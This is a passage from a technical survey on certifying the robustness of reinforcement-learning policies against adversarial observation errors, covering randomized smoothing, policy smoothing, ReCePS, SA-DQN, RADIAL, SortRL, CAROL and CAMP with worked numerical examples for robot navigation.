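*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the result that later work on policies builds on. For example, a network might map an observation x to "go" or "turn". Smoothing runs this network repeatedly, each time adding new Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each component of x. Each run outputs "go" with some probability p, and the smoothed network outputs whichever answer is more common.

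If an attacker shifts x by an error of length δ, the probability of "go" may fall. Because we know only p about the network, we have to assume the worst-case network consistent with p. The shift makes the noisy inputs land more often on some points and less often on others, and the ratio of the new density to the old rises steadily in the direction of the shift. The worst-case network outputs "turn" where this ratio is highest, which is everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

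The boundary has to leave a share p of the original noisy inputs on the "go" side. It therefore lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The attacker's shift brings the input closer to the boundary by δ, so the probability of "go" becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ ).

"Go" keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which is true for every δ smaller than

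R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.10 metres and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.128 metres. No method can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the least favourable network with this p changes its answer just beyond this radius.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from samples, and the estimate may be too high by chance. If 90 of 100 noisy runs give "go", the true p could be well below 0.9, and a radius of 0.128 metres could be too large. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a lower confidence bound on p. At 99.9% confidence, 90 out of 100 runs gives a bound of only 0.775 and a radius of 0.076 metres. With 90,000 out of 100,000, the bound rises to 0.897 and the radius to 0.126 metres.

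The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all n runs agree, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). That limits the radius to 1.5σ with 100 samples and to about 3.8σ with 100,000. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples per image and took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Getting an answer from the smoothed network without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples.

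Raising the noise level σ gives a larger certified radius for the same p, but it also hides details that the network needs, so p falls. On ImageNet, smoothing with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of photographs correctly, including 49% with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1.00, the method could certify a radius of 3.0 for 12% of photographs, but the share labelled correctly fell to 44%.

### A certified radius for one action

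A policy with Q-values can average them under noise instead of counting votes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, define the smoothed Q-value Q̃(s, a) as the average of Q(s + noise, a), and the smoothed policy takes the action with the highest average. If a₁ is that action and a₂ is the runner-up, the action provably stays the same for any error shorter than

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ], where qᵢ = (Q̃(s, aᵢ) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min).

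The fraction rescales each average to lie between 0 and 1, so it can be treated as a probability. V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest Q-values the network can output. For example, suppose V_min is −0.25 and V_max is 1, as with CADRL's rewards, σ is 0.1 metres, and the two best actions have average Q-values of 0.8 and 0.4. The rescaled values are then 0.84 and 0.52, and the radius is 0.047 metres.

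The radius depends on the range of the network's outputs, which is known to be 0 to 1 for a classifier but is not known for a Q-network. If the range in the example were −2 to 2, the same averages would give a radius of only 0.014 metres. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from a large set of valid states and clip any output that falls outside it. The proof then applies to the policy that uses the clipped values. Because the averages are estimated from samples, the method uses a lower confidence bound for the best action and an upper confidence bound for the runner-up, and certifies a radius only if the lower bound for the best action is higher than the upper bound for the runner-up.

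This is the first claim in the earlier table, that the action does not change.

### From actions to rewards

Wu and colleagues extend the guarantee from single actions to the total reward of an episode by using a tree search to follow every path that an attacker could force. At each state, the formula for r also gives the error needed to make the third-best action possible, then the fourth-best, and so on. For a given error limit ε, the search lists every action that might result, simulates each one, and repeats this at the states that follow. The lowest total reward among all finished paths is a lower bound on the total reward under attack.

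Suppose an episode has two decisions, with radii of 0.08 and 0.03 metres, and the undisturbed path earns 1. If ε is below 0.03, neither action can change and the bound is 1. If ε is between 0.03 and 0.08, the second action could change. If the alternative ends in a collision worth −0.25, the bound drops to −0.25.

The search covers an attacker who adapts to what the robot does, since any such attack follows one of the branches. But it works only if the same action in the same state always has the same result, so it cannot handle neighbours that move unpredictably. The search can also become very large. If two actions are possible at each of 30 steps, there are up to 2³⁰ paths, or about a billion. Pruning and reusing results for repeated states help, but do not remove the problem.

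Wu and colleagues' other approach smooths the episode as a whole. The robot adds fresh noise to each observation, acts on the result, and records its total reward. The attacker's errors over T steps form one long vector, and the total reward is a function of that vector, just as a classifier's label is a function of an image. If each error has length at most ε, the whole vector has length at most ε√T.

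The simplest version bounds the average return by how steeply it can change. It subtracts

(J_max − J_min) · √(2/π) · ε√T / σ

from the average measured under noise alone, where J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest possible returns. Take 100 steps with ε = 0.01 metres and σ = 0.1 metres, so that ε√T equals σ. Suppose that 95% of noisy episodes earn 1 and the other 5% end in a collision and earn −0.25. The average is 0.94 and the formula subtracts 1.00, so the guaranteed average is −0.06, which is of little use.

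A second version bounds a percentile of the return. The median return under attack is at least as high as the percentile Φ(−ε√T/σ) of the returns without an attack. In the example this is Φ(−1), or the 16th percentile. Only 5% of the episodes without an attack ended in a collision, so the 16th-percentile return is 1. At least half of attacked episodes are therefore guaranteed to earn 1.

Wu and colleagues applied these methods to policies from nine training methods, mainly on the Atari games Freeway and Pong. The percentile bound was much tighter than the bound on the average. For some policies, the tree search gave a bound equal to the reward the policy earned under an actual attack, so no better bound was possible. Policies with the same reward under attack sometimes had very different certificates. Some policies on Freeway still worked with σ as high as 1.0, whereas the suitable range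 on Pong was about 0.01 to 0.03. On Pong, the tree search gave bounds above zero only for small errors, and the radius for single actions rose and fell in a regular pattern over the episode.

### An attacker who watches and adapts

The proof behind the percentile bound treats the errors as a list fixed in advance, but a real attacker can watch the robot and choose each error during the episode. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) showed why the classifier proof doesn't cover such an attacker.

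In an episode of two steps, the two noisy observations together form a round Gaussian cloud. An attack fixed in advance shifts the cloud without changing its shape, so Cohen and colleagues' proof, which compares two round clouds of the same shape, still applies. But an attacker who sees the robot's first action can learn something about the noise. If the noise made a neighbour appear further to the right, the robot may swerve left, and the swerve reveals which way the noise went. The attacker can then push the second observation in one direction after a left swerve and in the other after a right swerve. This moves the two halves of the cloud in different directions, so the result is no longer a shifted copy of the original and the proof doesn't apply.

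Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof with an adaptive version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Their attacker has the budget B introduced in the first section, which limits the combined size of all errors in an episode. The attacker can divide this budget between steps in any way. It may know everything that has happened so far, including the noise at earlier steps, but has to choose each error before the robot draws that step's noise.

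The first step is to consider only attackers that follow a fixed rule. If an attacker makes random choices, some sequence of those choices does at least as much damage as the average, so always making the choices in that sequence is at least as strong an attack. The attacker can also be assumed to use the whole budget, since doing so doesn't weaken the worst case.

The main step works backwards from the end of the episode. Once the past is fixed, the errors at the last two steps are shifts of known lengths a and b. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the worst-case probability depends only on the combined length √(a² + b²). That length is the budget left at the earlier step, however the attacker divides it. A single error of that length at the earlier step is therefore equally harmful in the worst case. Repeating this replacement moves the entire budget to the first observation.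 Adapting therefore gains the attacker nothing in the worst case, because it only changes how a fixed budget is divided among the steps.

What remains is the one-dimensional problem that Cohen and colleagues had already solved. If the return is at least C with probability p when there is noise but no attack, then under any attack with budget B it is still at least C with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

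Among all the environments and policies with the same p, there is one in which attacking the first observation does exactly this much damage, though that is not necessarily the best strategy against a real robot. Kumar and colleagues constructed such a case, a game that ends after one step and gives the full reward for one action and nothing for the other. No better guarantee is therefore possible without more information about the robot or its surroundings.

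### How much of the guarantee survives

For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. If the budget equals σ, the guaranteed probability is Φ(0.645), or 0.74. The table gives other cases.

| Budget B | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.995 |
| σ | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 2σ | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 3σ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

An error of length d at each of T steps uses

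√( d² + d² + … + d² ) = d√T

of the budget. Consider one robot that passes a moving obstacle in 100 steps. With noise of σ = 0.1 metres on the obstacle's position, it reaches its goal in 95% of simulated episodes. If its sensor is wrong by 1 centimetre at every step, the errors use 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 metres of budget, which equals σ, so the robot still reaches its goal with a probability of at least 0.74. If the sensor is wrong by 10 centimetres at every step, the errors use 1 metre, or 10σ, and the guarantee is practically zero. To get back to 0.74, the robot would need noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre and would still have to succeed in 95% of episodes. It is hard to see how a robot could pass anything closely with an obstacle's position that uncertain.

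Longer episodes make this worse, because four times as many steps with the same sensor error use twice the budget. The formula allows an attacker who concentrates on a few critical moments no larger a budget than a sensor with a small constant error. The guarantee is therefore more useful against rare large errors than against persistent ones.

Kumar and colleagues' proof applies to any yes-or-no outcome of an episode, not just those about reward, so it also covers "no collision occurred". If 99% of noisy episodes are free of collisions, then at least 91% remain so under any attack with a budget of σ. This guarantee is closer to the fourth claim in the earlier table than a bound on reward is, but it is still a probability. It would rule out collisions only if p were exactly 1, which no finite number of test episodes can establish.

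To bound the average return, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula at many thresholds and add up the results. In the example with returns of 1 and −0.25, an attack with budget σ can lower the probability of earning 1 from 0.95 to no less than 0.74. The average return is then at least 0.74 × 1 − 0.26 × 0.25, or about 0.68, compared with −0.06 from the simpler formula.

The measured frequencies again need a correction. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, use the same one as Kumar and colleagues. It lowers the estimated probability at every threshold by

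√( ln(2/α) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of episodes and 1 − α the confidence. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this is 0.014. An observed frequency of 0.95 becomes 0.936, and the guaranteed probability at a budget of σ falls from 0.74 to 0.70. With 1,000 episodes it would be 0.63.

### The first certified returns

Kumar and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on cartpole, Freeway, Mountain Car and a single round of Pong. They computed each certificate from 10,000 episodes, at 95% confidence. On cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average return under any attack within the budget was higher than an ordinary policy's measured return under one particular attack.

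They also attacked the smoothed policies and did much less damage than the certificates allowed. They could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. A smoothed policy is hard to attack because it acts on one random draw of noise at each step, so an attack that works on average may fail on the draw the policy actually uses.

The method's certificate for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has scored 21 goals, was too low to be useful. The formula has to allow for an environment in which one early error ruins everything that follows, but in Pong each round barely depends on the one before, so an early error loses at most a point or so. An attacker must attack round after round to lower the average score. The budget needed for that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the noise that the policy can tolerate does not. A robot that makes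 many separate deliveries in a shift would have the same problem if we certified the shift as one episode.

A guarantee on the total reward can hold even when a guarantee on every action fails. In Pong, the player's moves matter most when the ball is close to the paddle, and a wrong move while the ball is far away may not affect the score. Kumar and colleagues guarantee only the total reward and allow individual actions to change.

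### Certifying the average directly

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, replace the thresholds with an optimisation problem. An attack changes how likely each possible episode is. Let z be the factor by which it multiplies an episode's probability, and J the episode's return. The average return under attack is then E[zJ], where E is the average over noisy episodes without an attack. The attacker can't choose z freely, because a small budget can only change the probabilities by so much. ReCePS expresses this limit as an f-divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, and looks for

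the lowest value of E[zJ] subject to E[z] = 1 and E[f(z)] ≤ D.

The function f determines how the method measures distance, and D follows from the budget and σ. There is one unknown z for every possible episode, so this problem can't be solved directly. It has a dual, however, with only two unknowns, ν > 0 and t:

the highest value of ν · ( t − D − E[ f*(t − J/ν) ] ),

where f* is a function computed from f. Any choice of ν and t gives a valid lower bound on the average return, and better choices give higher ones. Mu and colleagues therefore use 1,000 episodes to find good values of ν and t, then 10,000 new episodes to compute the bound at 99% confidence. The separate sets of episodes keep the search from exploiting lucky samples.

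The choice of f strongly affects the bound. One option, total variation, limits how much the probability of any event can change. For Gaussian noise and a budget of σ, the limit is 2Φ(0.5) − 1, or 0.383, so a collision probability of 0.05 could rise to 0.433, compared with 0.26 under policy smoothing. Another option, the hockey-stick divergence, has a parameter λ and limits how far an event's new probability can exceed λ times its old one. With λ = 3.14 and the same budget, the excess is at most 0.102, so the collision probability is at most 3.14 × 0.05 + 0.102, or 0.26, the same bound that policy smoothing gives.

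Mu and colleagues compared their bounds with those of Kumar and colleagues on cartpole and Freeway. The newer bounds were higher for larger budgets, especially on Freeway, though the advantage shrank as σ increased. Once the episodes were available, computing a bound for one budget on cartpole took 0.016 seconds with the newer method and 0.039 seconds with the older one. On Freeway, both methods took about 0.03 seconds.

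The improvement has to come from the spacing of the thresholds or from the way each method corrects for sampling error. Even if we knew the exact distribution of returns under noise, no valid method that uses only that distribution could guarantee more than Kumar and colleagues' limit. This is because we could build an environment with the same distribution in which the return falls steadily as the noise on the first observation rises. An attack on the first step there would reach the limit at every threshold at once.

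ReCePS also covers attacks that the earlier methods did not treat. One version limits the sum of the absolute values of all errors and uses total variation to derive its bound. The policy-smoothing bound with the same budget also applies here, which limits what this version adds, because the Euclidean length of a list of errors never exceeds the sum of their absolute values. In the collision example, the policy-smoothing bound is 0.26, compared with 0.433 from total variation.

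In the other version, the attacker changes the robot's actions instead of its observations, and the budget is the number of actions changed. Adding noise to the observations doesn't help against this attack, so the policy has to randomise its actions, both in training and in use. Mu and colleagues made their policy choose the worst action with a fixed probability at each step. A cartpole policy can still work under those conditions, but deliberately choosing the worst action is hard to justify for a robot near people.

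### When a few bad episodes matter more than the average

An average return can hide rare disasters, as the first section explained. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended ReCePS to a measure that gives bad episodes more weight:

U = (1/β) · ln E[ exp(βJ) ], with β below zero.

As β approaches zero, U approaches the ordinary average. For small values of β, U is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so variation between episodes lowers U more as β becomes more negative. In the running example, where 5% of episodes have a return of −0.25 and the rest have a return of 1, the average is 0.94, while U is 0.91 at β = −0.6 and 0.34 at β = −5. The certificate comes from the same optimisation as in ReCePS, with exp(βJ) in place of the return. If an attack raises the collision probability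 to 0.26, U at β = −0.6 falls to 0.58 and the average falls to 0.68.

Li and colleagues varied the β used in training separately from the β used in the certificate. For each task, they trained some policies to maximise the average return and others with increasing aversion to risk, then certified each policy at several levels of β. The three tasks were Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad, with noise of σ = 0.05; cartpole, with σ = 0.2; and a machine-replacement problem, with σ = 0.5.

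Risk-averse training generally led to higher certified bounds than ordinary training, even when the certificate was for the plain average. On Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as training became more risk-averse, with β going from −0.3 to −0.7, but fell at −0.8.

The machine-replacement problem suggests why a risk-averse policy can be more robust to observation errors. A machine wears out on a scale from 0 to 10. Leaving it alone is free, maintenance costs 2, and a machine that reaches the last stage needs a repair that costs 5. The best policy is to service the machine once its wear passes a threshold. A risk-averse policy sets the threshold lower, so when the machine is close to needing repair, its reading is far above the threshold and an observation error is unlikely to change the decision. If the threshold is too low, money is spent on maintenance that the machine doesn't need. Similarly,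 a robot that starts to turn well before it has to would be less affected by observation errors, but it would lose time if it turned much too early.

Li and colleagues found the largest advantage at large budgets, where the evidence is weakest. The budgets on Lunar Lander went up to 1, which is 20 times σ. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula, an attack that large can reduce even a probability of 0.9999 to nearly zero, so a valid bound can hardly exceed the lowest possible return. Differences between policies at such large budgets are therefore weak evidence of how the policies would perform under attack.

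Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. If the attacker spreads errors over the episode, the certificate needs the adaptive lemma of Kumar and colleagues. That lemma covers both divergences used here, total variation and hockey-stick, because each compares the probabilities of yes-or-no events.

### What the guarantee costs and where it stops

Certifying a total reward takes thousands of episodes. In tests by Kumar and colleagues in 2021, using one graphics card, an episode took between 0.12 and 0.20 seconds on cartpole and about 1.35 seconds on Freeway. At those speeds, running 10,000 episodes one after another would take around half an hour on cartpole and nearly four hours on Freeway. The episodes can also run in parallel, and they are run before the robot is in use. Running 10,000 episodes on real robots is rarely practical, so the certificate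 nearly always comes from a simulator. Smoothing a single action adds computation while the robot is in use, because a policy that averages Q-values has to run the network many times at every decision.

The noise also lowers the reward when nobody is attacking. Training with the same noise, as Kumar and colleagues did throughout, reduces this loss of reward. Wang and colleagues, who train policies specifically for larger certified radii, still report that the certified average return is far below what the same policy earns without noise, and that it drops rapidly to zero as the radius grows. Noise on a neighbour's position can make a robot take wider detours and hesitate more on every trip, including the great majority on which its sensors work well.

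The guarantee applies only to the smoothed policy. Suppose a network accelerates whenever it reads a neighbour's distance as almost exactly 2 metres. With noise of 0.1 metres, the reading rarely falls in that narrow band, so the smoothed policy does well in tests and gets a good certificate. If an operator then switches off the noise to make the robot's driving less jerky, the robot will accelerate every time a neighbour is 2 metres away. The noise must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who can read the robot's random number generator can choose an error that cancels the noise, and the proof no longer holds.

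A return certificate also holds only for the environment that produced the episodes, because the probability p is an average over that environment's starting positions, floor friction and neighbours. If the simulated neighbours give way in 95% of encounters and the real ones in 80%, p does not apply to the real environment, and the formula subtracts B/σ from the wrong number. Using a larger σ or running more simulated episodes cannot correct this. The same problem arises when the neighbours are robots with their own smoothed policies, because an error in one robot's observation then changes what all the others do.

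## Can a policy be trained so that its guarantees are stronger?

Ordinary training optimizes a policy's performance only on accurate observations. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a standard DQN on Pong until it won every point, for a score of 21. When they changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, it lost every point, scoring −21, and they could certify none of its actions. They then trained a second network with a penalty for sensitivity to such changes. It scored 21 even under attack, and they could certify every action it took.

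### A decision process with an attacker

The penalty comes from a model that Zhang and colleagues call the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. The new model adds a perturbation set B(s) for every state s and an attacker, who shows the policy a state ŝ from B(s). The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state s.

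For a fixed policy π, finding the worst attacker is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which the attacker's actions are the false observations and its reward is the policy's loss. The value of the policy under that attacker satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ].

Finding the best policy is harder, and there may not be one. Zhang and colleagues prove this with three states in a circle, where the policy can stay or move to the next state. The policy earns 1 point for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can show the policy any state.

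| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first policy would earn 100 from every state if nobody attacked it. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3 under attack, a policy must stay regardless of what it observes, because the attacker could show it any state. But then it earns nothing from state 1, where tossing a coin would earn 50. So no policy that decides from the current observation alone is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues leave policies with memory to future work. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by ranking policies on their average value over the likely starting states.

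### Penalising changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much value an attacker can destroy:

max over s of [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ of D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) ), where α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R_max.

V is the value without an attack, R_max is the largest possible absolute reward, and D is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions between the two observations. If the action probabilities barely change within each perturbation set, the policy loses little value under attack.

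The bound justifies a penalty during training, but it is too loose to serve as a certificate. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, but no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point in every state.

For a DQN, D is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. SA-DQN, the robust version, adds this penalty to the usual loss at each sampled state:

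max { max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c },

where a* is the best action at the true state and c is a small positive number. The penalty stops falling once a* leads every other action by at least c throughout the perturbation set. SA-PPO does the same for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that also suits continuous commands such as motor torques. There the policy outputs the mean μ(s) of a Gaussian distribution over actions, with covariance Σ, and the penalty is

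max over ŝ of ½ ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) ).

Both penalties contain a maximum that is hard to compute. Training can either search for a bad ŝ by following gradients, which may miss the worst one, or compute an upper limit on the penalty by bound propagation. On Pong, SA-DQN scored 21 under attack with either option, but Zhang and colleagues could certify all of its actions after training with bounds and none after training with search. On Freeway, training with bounds lowered the score without an attack from 34 to 30. With bounds, they could certify 98% of actions on Bank Heist and 48% on RoadRunner.

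Certifying every action in a run of Pong also certifies the run's total reward. Zhang and colleagues thought reward could not be certified for most tasks, but policy smoothing later made this possible for policies that act on observations with added noise.

### Putting worst-case bounds into the main loss

SA-DQN penalises a harmless change of action as much as a disastrous one. RADIAL-RL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes account of how good each action was. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, restate its loss for PPO. Ordinary PPO minimises the average of

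−min { rA, clip(r)A },

where A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's usual result. The ratio r compares the action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and "clip" keeps r close to 1. RADIAL replaces the new probability with a worst case over the perturbation set: the lowest possible value if the action was good and the highest if it was bad.

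Suppose a policy samples turning speeds with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and it tried 0.5. Bound propagation puts the mean between 0.2 and 0.6 under attack. If 0.5 was a good action, RADIAL uses a mean of 0.2, the bound furthest from 0.5, and r is 0.37. If it was a bad action, RADIAL uses a mean of 0.5, and r is 1.13. To lower the loss, training has to make good actions likely and bad ones unlikely throughout the perturbation set.

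The bounds can afterwards certify single actions, as with SA-DQN. Neither loss follows an attack through the steps that come after it.

### Building the limit into the network

Nie and colleagues' policy, SortRL, restricts the network itself to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if no input changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than ε. Under such an attack, the best action's score can fall and the runner-up's can rise by at most ε each, so the action stays the same as long as the gap between them is more than 2ε. The certified radius is therefore at least half the gap, which is 0.05 for scores of 0.30 and 0.20. Computing this radius takes one run of the network and no bound propagation.

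Each unit in this network adds a learned offset to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and sums them with fixed weights 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. These weights add up to at most 1, so a unit cannot amplify a change in its inputs.

Such a network is difficult to train by reinforcement learning directly, because its outputs need a correction that depends on a stable set of inputs. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary policy first, record its actions in 100,000 game states, and train the new network to copy them. The loss is

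λ · (error in copying the action) + (penalty if the gap is below θ),

where θ is the target gap and λ falls during training, so that copying comes first and robustness later.

Nie and colleagues compared the methods on several Atari games. The table gives the share of actions certified for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, and the score under an attack of up to 5/255.

| | Pong: certified | Pong: score | RoadRunner: certified | RoadRunner: score |
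|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 0% | −20.9 | 0% | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 100% | −19.8 | 60% | 3,350 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 89% | 21 | 99% | 23,820 |
| SortRL | 100% | 21 | 99.98% | 40,905 |

The Pong results show that a certificate implies little about performance beyond its radius. SA-DQN had every action certified at 1/255 but lost almost every point at 5/255, while RADIAL had fewer actions certified at 1/255 and lost no points at 5/255.

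The near-perfect rates on Atari probably would not carry over to robots. If states vary continuously and a policy turns left in some and right in others, there is a border between them where the certified radius is zero. Training can move this border away from the states the robot usually visits, but cannot remove it. Two Atari screens that call for different actions usually differ by far more than 1/255 in some pixels, so there is room for a border between them. Robots that meet head-on have no such room. In the corridor example, an error of 4 cm was enough to reverse the choice of side.

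### Certifying a return with a learned model

In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri aim for a bound on the return. Their method, CAROL, trains a model of the environment alongside the policy, then applies abstract interpretation to the two together. Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values instead of single values, and CAROL's sets are boxes with a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. At every step, CAROL widens the box of possible states by ε to get the possible observations, then passes those through the policy to get the possible actions. It passes the states and actions through the model, widens the result by the model's error, and adds up the lowest possible reward from each step.

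In the paper's example, the state starts at 1 and the action equals the observation. The reward and the next state both equal the state plus the action, apart from noise that averages zero. With ε = 0.5, the first observation lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the next state both lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The second observation then lies between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The guaranteed average return over two steps is 1.5 + 2.5 = 4, compared with 6 without an attack.

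The training loss is

(ordinary loss) + λ · ( R₀ − R_min − Δ ),

where R₀ is the predicted return without an attack, R_min is the guaranteed return and Δ is the loss that the designer will tolerate. The weight λ rises as long as the guaranteed loss exceeds Δ. In the experiments, training looked only one step ahead, and the certificates covered longer runs.

Boxes, like the simplest bounds on a network, ignore how quantities vary together, so they tend to widen quickly. Suppose a controller corrects half of the observed deviation at each step, again with ε = 0.5. The true deviation, starting from zero, never exceeds 0.5. But the box calculation treats the deviation and the correction as unrelated, so its bound on the deviation reaches 28 after ten steps. Yang and colleagues use CROWN, the tighter form of bound propagation, for the final certificates, but the bounds still loosen as the run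 gets longer.

CAROL was tested on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the policy makes a jointed body hop, walk or run. Training used ε between 0.05 and 0.075, but certificates were computed only for ε = 1/255, or about 0.004. Even at this smaller ε, the bounds were no longer good at 10 steps for the four-legged Ant and at 20 steps for the two-legged HalfCheetah. A standard episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. CAROL's bounds were still higher than those for SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which were not trained to improve these bounds.

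The certificate is also only as good as the model. *Policy Optimization with Robustness Certificates*, an earlier version of the paper, set the model's error to zero. The later one uses an error limit that the model met in 90% of measurements, taken in states that random policies reached. To account for the other 10%, the theorem subtracts

[ 1 − 0.9^T ] · C

from the computed bound, where T is the number of steps and C is a remainder that depends on T. The factor in brackets is 0.65 for 10 steps and 0.88 for 20. The theorem also subtracts a term for sampling error. The bounds that Yang and colleagues plot are the values before either subtraction, so the return that the theorem guarantees is lower.

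### Training for a larger smoothing radius

Training with the smoothing noise helps a policy cope with it but does not directly aim for a larger certified radius. Wang and colleagues designed CAMP to directly increase the certified radius of Q-networks. Two other methods, S-DQN and S-PPO, also train policies specifically for smoothing.

Training cannot increase the radius directly by gradient ascent, because the radius is the result of a search. The search fixes a target ξ for the average return and finds the largest budget at which the certified average is still at least ξ. Wang and colleagues replace this search with a simpler quantity in three steps.

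The certified average is a sum over many thresholds. If all returns are positive, dropping every term except the one for the lowest sampled return, J₁, leaves a valid but lower bound:

J₁ · Φ( Φ⁻¹(P₁) − B/σ ),

where P₁ is a lower confidence bound on the probability of a return of at least J₁. Setting this equal to ξ and solving for the budget B gives the substitute radius:

σ [ Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/J₁) ].

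For example, suppose σ is 0.2 and the lowest of 10,000 returns is 100. At 95% confidence, P₁ is 0.986, so an average return of 80 is guaranteed up to a budget of 0.27.

Training cannot follow this formula either, because J₁ and P₁ come from counting sampled episodes. The second step therefore uses a "soft" radius that depends on the average return J̄ under noise:

σ [ Φ⁻¹( (J̄ − J_min)/(J_max − J_min) ) − Φ⁻¹( (ξ − J_min)/(J_max − J_min) ) ].

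The third step breaks the problem into single decisions. Wang and colleagues show that the best achievable return does not fall if the error at each step stays below a local radius, which has the same form as the one in CROP. It grows with the gap between the two highest Q-values, so CAMP trains the network to widen that gap:

λ · max { 0, η − [ Q(s + noise, a₁) − Q(s + noise, a₂) ] },

where a₁ and a₂ are the network's two best actions and η is the target gap, which CAMP sets to the range of Q-values in the current batch.

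A wider gap at each step does not guarantee a larger radius for the whole episode, so the link between the three radii is only a reason to expect improvement. Wang and colleagues compute the final certificate by policy smoothing from 10,000 episodes, and it is valid however the policy was trained.

Adding the gap loss directly to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate its Q-values, probably because raising the highest Q-value widens the gap, and Q-learning then uses that inflated value as a target for earlier states. Wang and colleagues solve this with policy imitation, which uses two networks. The reference network learns Q-values in the usual way from noised observations. The primary network, which the agent will use after training, learns to prefer the same actions but does not have to match the reference network's Q-values. The gap loss applies only to the primary network,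 and only where the reference network also rates a₁ above a₂. In the small tasks, the two networks train together, taking turns to act and storing their experience separately. For Atari, the reference network trains first, and the primary network starts as a copy of it and trains for another million steps.

The tests covered cartpole with one or five frames of input, a simulated motorway, and the Atari games Pong (one round), Freeway and Bank Heist. The baselines were training with Gaussian noise and, on the smaller tasks, NoisyNet, which randomises the network's weights. CAMP's certified returns were higher on every task, though only slightly on the Atari games. The largest gain was on cartpole with five frames and σ = 0.4, where CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets from 0.2 to 1.0. CAMP also did much better than the baselines on the motorway, where the network observes the positions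 and speeds of nearby cars. The motorway is the benchmark closest to collision avoidance, but only one car runs the learned policy.

Training took about twice as long in most tasks. On a graphics processor, cartpole with one frame took 0.98 hours instead of 0.47, and Freeway took 30 instead of 15. Wang and colleagues also recorded the smallest gap between the two best Q-values over 10,000 episodes of cartpole. It was zero for the baselines and at most about 0.0002 for CAMP, which is too small to protect the action in those states. Gaps this small are expected if every policy has a border between actions.

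### How far to trust scores under attack

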